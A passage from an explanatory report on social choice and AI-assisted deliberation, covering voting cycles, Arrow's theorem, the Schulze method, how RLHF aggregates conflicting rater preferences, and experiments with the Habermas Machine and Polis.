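
The Germans were responding to a description, and people may feel differently once they have tried it, as Parisi and colleagues' participants seem to. But those participants had already agreed to take part in an online experiment, so we can't tell from their approval how many others would have declined the invitation. Most people invited to a real deliberation have never been in a discussion run by AI. AI may also bring in people who would otherwise stay away, for example by translating or simplifying the discussion. To find out whether AI deters more people than it attracts, organisers could randomly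 vary whether the invitation mentions AI and compare who turns up.

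## Turning individual rankings into a stable collective choice

Discussion rarely brings everyone to the same answer, so organisers still have to combine rankings that conflict. The result should depend on what people want, not on the order of the votes or the number of similar options on the ballot. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority voting can't always produce such a result.

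### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose 99 people have to choose between coal (x), gas (y) and wind (z) for their region's electricity:

- 33 rank them x, y, z
- 33 rank them y, z, x
- 33 rank them z, x, y

Then 66 people prefer x to y, 66 prefer y to z, and 66 prefer z to x. Whatever the group picks, there is another option that two-thirds of its members prefer. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also decide the winner. If the group votes on x against y and then on the winner against z, z wins. Starting with y against z makes x the winner, and starting with z against x makes y the winner.

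If the last 33 people change their ranking to z, y, x, wind is still their favourite, but they now like coal least. Gas then beats both coal and wind by 66 to 33, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that no other option beats in a head-to-head vote. Gas is still the first choice of only a third of the group.

This works because the preferences are now single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line, x, y, z, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The people who ranked them z, x, y didn't fit this line because they put the middle option last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people all fit the same line, the middle person's favourite beats every other option. Here the middle person is the 50th of the 99, who prefers gas.

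### Arrow's theorem and the Schulze method

Other voting rules run into related trouble. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers a to b, so does the group.
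- The group's order of a and b depends only on how people order those two, not on what they think of c.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) makes the link to Condorcet explicit by constructing cycles from Arrow's other conditions.

Every rule therefore violates at least one of these conditions. A rule restricted to single-peaked preferences violates the first, and most voting rules violate the fourth. In Revel and Pénigaud's seven-voter example of this, b won the Borda count although four voters preferred a to b. If c had not been on the ballot, a would have won.

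The Schulze method keeps as much majority information as possible. It treats each majority as a link between two options, and a chain is as strong as its smallest majority. Option a ranks above option b if the strongest chain from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain from b to a.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The strongest chain from A to B is the direct one, with a strength of 12. The chain from B to A runs through C and has a strength of 13, the smaller of its two majorities, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, with chain strengths of 13 to 12, and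 therefore wins. With three options, the method amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle.

On the same ballots, C wins under the Borda count, but A wins under instant run-off voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes.

The Schulze method always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and adding near-duplicates of an option doesn't change which of the other options wins. Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine uses it in a simulated election between draft statements. But the method doesn't always produce a single winner. In the electricity example with the cycle, all three majorities are the same size, so the result is a three-way tie.

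### Whether discussion prevents cycles

In a large group, somebody will nearly always fail to fit the line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, therefore measured how close a group comes:

S = (largest number of people whose rankings fit one ordering of the options) / (number of people)

In the electricity example, S is 66/99, or 0.67, with the cycle and 1 without it. If nobody ranks two options equally, S can't fall below 0.67 with three options, 0.33 with four or 0.13 with five, so scores for different numbers of options aren't directly comparable. In simulations, a Condorcet winner becomes more likely as S rises.

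List and colleagues calculated S before and after discussion for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls:

| Issue | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy policy, six Texas polls | 4 | 0.37–0.64 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Goals of energy policy, three of the Texas polls | 4 or 5 | 0.24–0.44 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Future of New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
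| Australia's head of state | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

S rose on all ten of the Texas energy and tax-sharing issues, by about 0.13 on average. It barely changed on the airport, the Australian head of state and the monarchy, which people had already heard a lot about.

On the ten issues with a measure of knowledge, S rose by an average of 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end and 0.05 among the others. On the monarchy, it rose from 0.71 to 0.80 in the better-informed group and fell from 0.58 to 0.48 in the other. This suggests that people were working out how the options related to one another, not just copying a politician they liked.

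Discussion increased agreement on the favourite option on only four of the 13 issues. In New Haven, the options ran from full local control of tax revenue, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. Before the discussion, 36% of those with a favourite chose local control and 40% chose state incentives. Afterwards, 39% chose voluntary agreements and 34% chose state incentives. First choices were about as divided as before, but far more people's rankings fitted the order from local control to compulsory sharing. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement, meaning that people agree on what the choice is about even though they disagree on what to choose.

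New Haven also provides the best evidence that the discussion itself raised S. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In both groups, S for tax sharing rose mostly or entirely while the group was discussing tax sharing.

In three of the Texas polls, the increase may have occurred mainly because discussion helped people form a ranking at all. Many had no clear favourite beforehand, and people who rank options equally can count as not fitting the line. In one poll, the number with a recorded favourite rose from 149 to 224 out of 232. Across the three polls, the number with a favourite rose by 41–50%, while the number who fitted the line rose by only 33–37%. This can't explain much of the change in New Haven, where 120 of the 132 participants already had a favourite.

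Every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion. So the polls show preferences moving in a direction that makes cycles less likely, but they include no case in which discussion removed a cycle. Discussion changed which option won on eight of the 13 issues.

### Agreeing on what the question is about

Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that meta-agreement may be even more demanding than agreement on the answer. People have to see the issue in terms of the same consideration, place the options in the same order and then rank them by distance from their favourite. Ottonelli and Porello also think this leaves too little room for pluralism.

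One of their examples shows why. The options are to ban religious schools, allow private ones, or fund them publicly, ordered from least to most religious education. Someone who cares most about equality might prefer a ban, with public funding second, because private schools serve only families who can pay. That ranking is reasonable, but it puts the middle option last. If discussion persuades this person to consider only the amount of religious education, a cycle becomes less likely, but the person is now ignoring equality, which is a relevant reason.

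The objection is strong against organisers who try to get everyone onto one line, but weaker against List and colleagues' measurements, because a group can have a Condorcet winner even if many of its members don't fit the line. People can also end up on the same line without sharing a view of the issue, for example by following different parties whose positions already lie along it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) uses computer simulations of group discussion in which participants can rank options equally, as people often do in practice. Discussion generally moved the simulated groups towards preferences that majority voting can combine without cycles. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences, whether or not participants reached meta-agreement.

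An outcome can also become more predictable because people are reluctant to change a draft. In a model by Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, random pairs of people take turns revising a proposal on a scale from 0 to 1:

new draft = (1 − λ) × median(first person's ideal, second person's ideal, old draft) + λ × old draft

λ measures how strongly people stick to the old draft. If the draft is at 0.2 and two people want 0.6 and 0.9, they move it to 0.6 when λ is 0 but only to 0.4 when λ is 0.5.

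In the long run, a higher λ makes the drafts vary less, but it also makes the first draft matter for longer. If the same people revise two different first drafts with λ at 0.8, on average between 11% and 35% of the difference between the drafts remains after ten rounds, compared with at most 0.1% with λ at 0. An organiser who stops early could therefore mistake the influence of the first draft for a stable group preference.

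### What RLHF does when raters disagree

Fitting a reward model to many people's comparisons is also a way of aggregating preferences. Conitzer and colleagues point out that standard RLHF assumes each response has one correct score, which raters report with some random error. When raters disagree because they have different values, no such score exists, and the fitted score is a compromise that depends on the training formula.

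If the reward model can give each response any score and raters compare every pair equally often, its scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters. Two rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner, because three of the five raters prefer it to each alternative. But response 1 gets 7 Borda points and response 3 gets 6, so a language model fully trained on these scores would always give response 1.

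That isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody puts response 1 last and two people put response 3 last. But the developers may not realise they have made a choice. The result also depends on which comparisons they collect. If the raters never compare responses 1 and 2, response 3 gets the highest score. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that collecting extra comparisons of, say, longer or more controversial responses changes the voting rule in this way.

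Near-duplicate responses, which chatbots often produce, are another problem. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer response C to response I, and someone adds a copy of I that everyone ranks just below the original. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, C gets 104 points and I gets 148, so I wins although no one has changed their mind. If only first places count, duplicates can instead hurt the option they copy. Conitzer and colleagues imagine 52% of a group preferring a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

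*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features can even go against a unanimous preference. Suppose the features are length and politeness. One group of raters likes both equally, while a smaller group dislikes length and doesn't care about politeness. For some sets of responses, training produces a score that rewards length and almost ignores politeness. If one response is then 0.01 units shorter and 0.02 units politer than another, both groups prefer it, but it gets the lower score because it is shorter.

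The same proof shows that these models can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. It covers the loss functions that developers normally use, but it doesn't show how often either failure occurs. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. They found that somewhat more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can fail too. In an idealised setting with evenly spread comparisons, the simple models always respected unanimity but could still contradict the majority.

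Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures, provided that the features can represent each rater's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, avoid that assumption by adding a correction to each response's score. When majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough of these preferences to break the cycles but keep all the unanimous ones. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so they also trained a score that works without them. On real data from a deliberation experiment, this score had 16% fewer violations than the standard method, so most violations remained.

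### Cycles among many possible responses

A reward model gives every response a number, and numbers can't go in a circle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference only when there are no cycles. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As n grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

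The proof assumes at least three raters, who each rank all the responses without ties and independently of one another. In the simplest version, every possible ranking is equally likely. In a more general version, some responses can be more popular than others, but only up to a fixed factor, however many responses there are.

These assumptions make cycles much more likely than they would be among people who share a way of looking at the issue. They also treat near-duplicates as options that people rank independently, although a rater who dislikes one version of a response will usually dislike the others. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, so a developer can't use it to work out how many responses it takes for cycles to become likely. A cycle among bad responses does no harm if another response beats them all.

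A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability.

Liu and colleagues favor letting the model vary its answers. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a model to give a mix of responses that no other response would beat on average. In the electricity example with a cycle, the model would give each option a third of the time. For the 23 voters, it would give B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11.

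Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that it picks a Condorcet winner when there is one and handles near-duplicates consistently. Random choice suits a chatbot, which already varies its answers, better than a government that has to pass one law.

The mix that Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If the same 51% of raters prefer one response to all the others, the fully trained model always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer. Other proposals address this problem. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having the chatbot list several typical answers, or building different systems for different groups. Halpern (2025), in *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, proposes a set of models that together cover a wider range of preferences.

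### When a collective choice counts as stable

A group's choice is stable in the fullest sense if:

- it is a Condorcet winner;
- it would probably win again with a different sample of people;
- it still wins if someone adds a near-duplicate, removes a losing option or changes the order of the votes;
- nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Organisers can check for a Condorcet winner by counting every head-to-head contest. Nobody seems to have tested yet whether AI-supported discussion makes one more likely. It might, since AI can help groups share facts, and the better-informed participants in List and colleagues' polls moved closest to judging the options along a single line. Córdova and colleagues' groups voted unanimously more often with AI, but agreement on an answer doesn't show whether people who still disagree have come to see the question in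 the same way.

Organisers can test whether the winner depends on the sample by repeatedly drawing people at random from their data, recounting, and seeing how often the same option wins. If 52% of a population prefer gas to wind, a random sample of 1,000 would still put wind ahead about one time in ten. The most direct evidence that AI can help concerns this sampling problem. In one experiment, AI-predicted answers brought estimates from a very small Brazilian sample much closer to those for the full group. But the experiment measured how closely the win rates matched, not whether the winner stayed the same, and the gains in Wei and Zhu's larger surveys were small.

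A suitable voting rule solves most of the problems caused by near-duplicate options and the order of votes, without AI. Language models could help by finding options that mean the same thing before people vote. Ghafouri and colleagues have used a model to find similar prompts in rating data, but no one has tested whether this makes a group's choice more stable.

Misreporting is harder to rule out. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, if three or more options can win, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one person decide everything. RLHF is vulnerable too. In Liu and colleagues' five-rater example, three people want response 3 but get response 1. If two of them falsely rank response 1 last, its Borda score falls from 7 to 5 and response 3 wins with 6.

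When people are choosing a point on a scale, using the median can keep them from gaining by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters give a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted, but the median stays at 6. Majority voting offers the same protection when the options have a known order along a line and everyone's preferences, and the rankings they submit, place closer options above farther ones on each side of their favorite.

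Conitzer and colleagues propose having a group of people rank each set of responses and combining the rankings with an openly chosen voting rule before training the reward model. Developers could then pick a rule that handles near-duplicates well and is harder to manipulate, but the proposal did not include an experiment showing that it works.

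## Drafting one statement that a group can endorse

A voting rule can only choose among the options on the ballot, so whoever writes the options strongly influences the result. A language model can write new options based on what people say they want. The best-tested system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who by their account held that rational people would come to agree if they discussed an issue under ideal conditions.

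### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something everyone might accept. Participants never talk to one another. For a group of five, one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
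2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements. The experiments used 16, and the designers' later essay gives 32 as an example.
3. A smaller reward model estimates, from each person's opinion, how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these estimates into a predicted ranking for each person.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
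5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Everyone chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

So a statement has to win a simulated election before anyone reads it, and then a real one before it can represent the group.

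### From adding scores to combining rankings

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe an earlier version that worked in much the same way but had no critiques and chose statements by adding up predicted approval. If u₁ to uₙ are the approval scores that the reward model predicts for n people, a statement's score was

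W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. With α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest individual score, so the system picks whichever statement its least satisfied reader likes best. For example, a statement with scores of 6, 6 and 2 beats one with 5, 4 and 4 on the average, but loses if only the lowest score counts.

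In practice, the choice of α did not reliably change how people rated the statements. The version that used the average already raised both the group's approval and that of the least satisfied person.

In a 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding scores is questionable because it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and, like any average, may reward people who exaggerate. Suppose three people would score statement A 5, 5 and 1, and statement B 4, 4 and 7. B wins by 15 points to 11, although two of the three prefer A. This result is unfair if the third person simply uses stronger language than the others. Rankings remove this advantage, but they also discard useful information if the third person really has much more at stake.

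### How one wrong prediction can change the winner

Suppose the system has drafted statements A, B and C for five people. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so it wins, even though only one person ranks it first.

Suppose the reward model makes one mistake, swapping two statements in the fifth person's ranking so that it predicts A, B, C. Then A beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and wins instead.

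Such mistakes are most likely to change the result of the simulated election when the group is closely divided, which is also when mediation is most useful. If the model correctly predicts each person's preference between A and B 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will identify the winner of a 3–2 contest only about 62% of the time. If all five people prefer the same statement, it will be right about 90% of the time.

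The real vote limits the damage if participants see both statements, because they can still choose B. But if the simulated election eliminates B, they won't know it existed.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for length (the AI statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105).

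This is a modest advantage over ordinary people with some training. It doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator, who could normally also ask questions and revise the text. Neither the human nor the AI statements went through a round of critiques in this experiment.

A group of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the AI statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the AI statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. According to the article's summary, outside judges found the AI statements fairer, but leaving out the writer's own opinion is only one part of fairness.

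The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. Another experiment tested whether this was just because they had put more work into the revised statement. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered.

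The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to the 2026 essay, the simulated election raised endorsement the most. In the 2022 version, however, fine-tuning the writing model on well-rated statements improved agreement more than choosing the best of 16 drafts did. The selection step may have improved between the two versions, but the ablations used different comparisons, so they can't establish that.

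### How opinions moved

Before and after the session, participants said whether they agreed with a position on each issue. The researchers measured how united a group was by the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed. If four people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 points.

The gap grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides changes the gap by 40 points, so this is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

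In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups became no more united, so reading others' opinions doesn't seem to be enough to increase agreement. But these participants wrote no critiques, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the statements from that of thinking harder about the question. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the convergence came from the mediation process more than from anything special about AI.

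Tessler and colleagues also ran a small online citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions, without expert evidence. Opinions across the groups shifted in the same direction on five of them:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
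| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't move. Groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is some evidence that the system didn't steer people, but it isn't precise enough to rule out a small effect. The assembly also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from spending an hour on the questions. Since the surveys came immediately before and after each session, the results don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

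### How much weight minorities got

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used another model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight w in

statement's position = w × (minority's position) + (1 − w) × (majority's position)

On average, 29% of a group was in the minority, and the minority had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, so the minority had a small influence on the revision. If the majority is at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority is at 0.2, this moves the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

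This measure covers only how far a text leans towards yes or no. A statement can lean by the right amount and still leave out the minority's main reason or demand.

Although the statements made some concessions to the minority, participants on balance moved towards the majority's view. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators using a newer model. The nearest equivalent, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), compared GPT-5, a human mediator and no mediator, but the task was to settle a dispute between a seller and a buyer, not to write a statement for a group. *Habermolt* (2026) keeps the Schulze method but has AI agents write and rank the statements on people's behalf.

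Tessler and colleagues tried prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was much larger and newer than the models in their system. It did worse than their system, mainly because their reward model had learned from people's rankings in this task. They expect that fine-tuning a larger model in the same way would work even better. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so a current model might not need the special training.

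In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) reran the procedure with Llama 3.1, a small open model, on three questions from the original data. They also tested methods that build a statement a few words at a time and check at each step how well it suits the least satisfied person. To score a finished statement, they prompted Llama to write as each participant would and measured how improbable the statement was under each prompt. The final score is the improbability for the worst-matched participant, so lower is better.

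| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keep the four best partial drafts and extend them (beam search) | 2.87 |
| Look a few words ahead before choosing the next one | 4.18 |
| Write four complete drafts and pick the best | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run on Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The ranking is weak evidence of what people would prefer. The top three methods selected words or drafts using the same kind of score that decided the comparison. The original statements came from a different model, and Llama would probably assign their wording a lower probability regardless of content. No participant rated the new statements. In a separate test on 42 people's views about abortion, a similar score was only weakly related to how people rated statements.

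Checking for fairness during the writing is still useful, because choosing among finished drafts can't help if they all leave out the same person's views.

### Whether agreement should be the goal

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine always has to produce an agreement. The process can't end with the finding that people's positions are irreconcilable, though that may be the most important thing to learn. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement for a discussion to be worthwhile, but that they need not reach it, and that any conclusion should remain open to challenge. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but has doubts about what kind of agreement such a system generates and how well it includes different moral outlooks.

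Part of Palomo Hernández's criticism applies only to the 2022 version of the system. He describes the system as maximising the group's total predicted approval, but the designers had since replaced that method with rankings. He also objects that an AI wrote the questions and the designers filtered them, but acknowledges that people could use the system on their own questions.

The point about agreement is harder to answer. The designers say in the 2026 essay that a group statement can set out both what people agree on and where they still differ. That is possible, but because the selection step rewards approval, a draft that spells out a disagreement will win only if the reward model predicts that people will rank it above a draft that glosses over it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes requiring every draft to name the conflicts that remain, which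 would address the problem more directly than hoping that such drafts win.

Other critics think the process loses too much by keeping people apart. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call it "deliberation without citizens" because participants supply opinions and ratings but never have to answer one another. They also fear that such tools draw attention away from parties, unions and social movements, which let people exert power together. They say this second objection also applies to citizens' assemblies run entirely by humans.

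Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a more testable criticism in *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in the computing magazine CACM. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand the people they disagreed with. Sætra worries that the machine produces agreeable wording but leaves the underlying conflict unaddressed, and that people will question its statements less because they assume a computer is neutral.

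The designers concede much of this. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler, at an event that year, called the method "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. The essay adds that people may be more honest when they contribute privately and nobody is judging them. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressure to adopt a view. But these answers don't show what participants thought of one another. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning groups to the machine, a moderated discussion or both, and asking participants what they think of their opponents before and after.

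### Fairness, scale and checking

According to the 2026 essay, the voting rule treats everyone equally only if the reward model predicts everyone's ranking equally well. If its predictions are less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views, those people effectively lose part of their vote. The designers suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking follow-up questions when a prediction is uncertain. Either measure could have saved statement B in the five-person example.

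The candidate statements also need to cover a fair range of views. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates diverse. If all 16 favour the majority, even an accurate reward model and a fair voting rule can't select a statement the minority likes.

In principle, the system could combine a thousand opinions, but the experiments involved groups of about five. The designers warn that statements for much larger groups could become short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the system had invented or omitted opinions.

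The designers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. People at each table could check whether their statement was accurate and see what happened to it at the next level. The designers also propose using a second AI to point out flaws in the drafts. They say both ideas need testing.

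Working in levels can distort the result, however. If each level adopted its majority's view, only 216 out of 1,000 people could decide the outcome (6 out of 10 people at 6 out of 10 tables in 6 out of 10 clusters). Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but it also means that a view held by 20% of people would be in the minority at nearly every table. If each table dropped it as a minor point, the final statement would leave out something that 200 people had said. Organisers should therefore pass minority views up along with the agreed text.

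The system doesn't check facts either. If most participants believe something false, the statement may repeat it.

### Why endorsement is different from accuracy

A statement can win wide approval without showing what people want. Everyone can endorse "roads should be safe and drivers should be treated fairly", but a government can't use it to set a speed limit.

Bakker and colleagues give a less extreme example, which they picked at random from the statements based on three opinions about a divisive question. The question was whether to lower speed limits. One person wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and was glad that they were lower near schools and parks.

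The statement said the current limits were appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. All three people could find something in it to like, but two had asked for lower limits in at least some places, and the third might well have accepted them in built-up areas. The second person's concern about pollution appeared only as a topic for driver education. A minister who read only the statement would conclude that nobody wanted the limits changed.

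To test whether the statements depended on what the group had written, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions. The excluded members rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others did, but rated the statements' quality about the same. This shows that the system uses people's opinions rather than just writing something with generic appeal. But the difference in agreement is small, so much of the approval must come from other things, such as good writing or views that most of the group shares anyway.

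In the 2024 experiments, participants said in two-thirds of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In the other third, they preferred their own words. This is better evidence of the statement's accuracy than endorsement is, because participants compared it with something they had written themselves. However, they were still judging a polished text at the end of a process designed to bring people together.

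Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of the group's statement to the contributions behind it, and regenerating the statement without those contributions to see whether the clause disappears. Participants could then challenge a clause that misrepresents them. This would show whose words influenced the statement, but a clause with a clear source could still be too vague to be useful.

To test the statement's accuracy directly, researchers could ask the participants to vote privately on several specific proposals, such as a 20 mph limit near schools. Outsiders would then read only the group statement and predict the votes. If these outsiders did no better than people who had seen only the question, the statement would contain little information about what the group wants, however many members endorsed it. Researchers could also run the system again on the same opinions and give the new statement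 to other outsiders. If the two sets of predictions differed, the result would depend partly on which drafts the model happened to write.

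## Sorting written opinions and selecting a representative set

A single statement suits a group that mostly agrees. When people want incompatible things, a government learns more from a few statements that show what each camp wants and how large it is. This requires sorting the opinions first, and a big consultation can bring in tens of thousands of them. Software can sort them by how people vote on one another's statements, by the text itself, or by both.

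### How Polis groups people and scores statements

Polis is an online platform where people post short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but can't reply to them. Taiwan's government has used it to consult the public on national policy, and Anthropic used it in Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draft principles for a chatbot.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis uses this table to group people. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, then reduces the table to two dimensions, which puts people who voted alike close together on a map. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups, and none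 of these steps needs a language model.

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely each cluster is to agree with a statement and multiplies the results. Suppose there are two clusters, one of 900 people and one of 100:

| Statement | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 73% | 0.08 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

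A wins a simple count, but B has the higher product. Polis also looks for statements typical of one cluster. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes these as statements that the cluster's members are much more likely to support than outsiders are. A is a good example, since people in the larger cluster are eight times as likely as outsiders to support it.

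The product gives the cluster of 100 people as much influence over the ranking as the cluster of 900. That is useful for finding proposals that both clusters could accept, but it doesn't measure what the population wants. The product can also be very unstable. If only ten people in the small cluster have voted on A, and one of them switches from "disagree" to "agree", A's product doubles from 0.08 to 0.16.

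The results depend on the clusters, which are partly an artefact of the method. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that Polis can't return a single group because it only considers between two and five. It therefore divides participants even when they agree on nearly everything. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that the technique for drawing the map wasn't designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that some people end up in a cluster whose centre is far from their own views.

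### Reading consultation responses

When a government asks for comments on a proposal, people mostly respond in free text, and nobody votes on the responses. In Britain, the Department for Transport alone runs about 55 consultations a year. Analysts read the responses, draw up a list of themes, and record which themes each response mentions. A language model can do this by first proposing themes from the responses, such as "training for practitioners" or "cost to small clinics", which officials can edit, and then labelling each response with the themes that apply.

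The British government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult that works this way. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as fillers. They compared its labels with those of human reviewers using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (labels both assigned) / (labels the tool assigned + labels the reviewers assigned)

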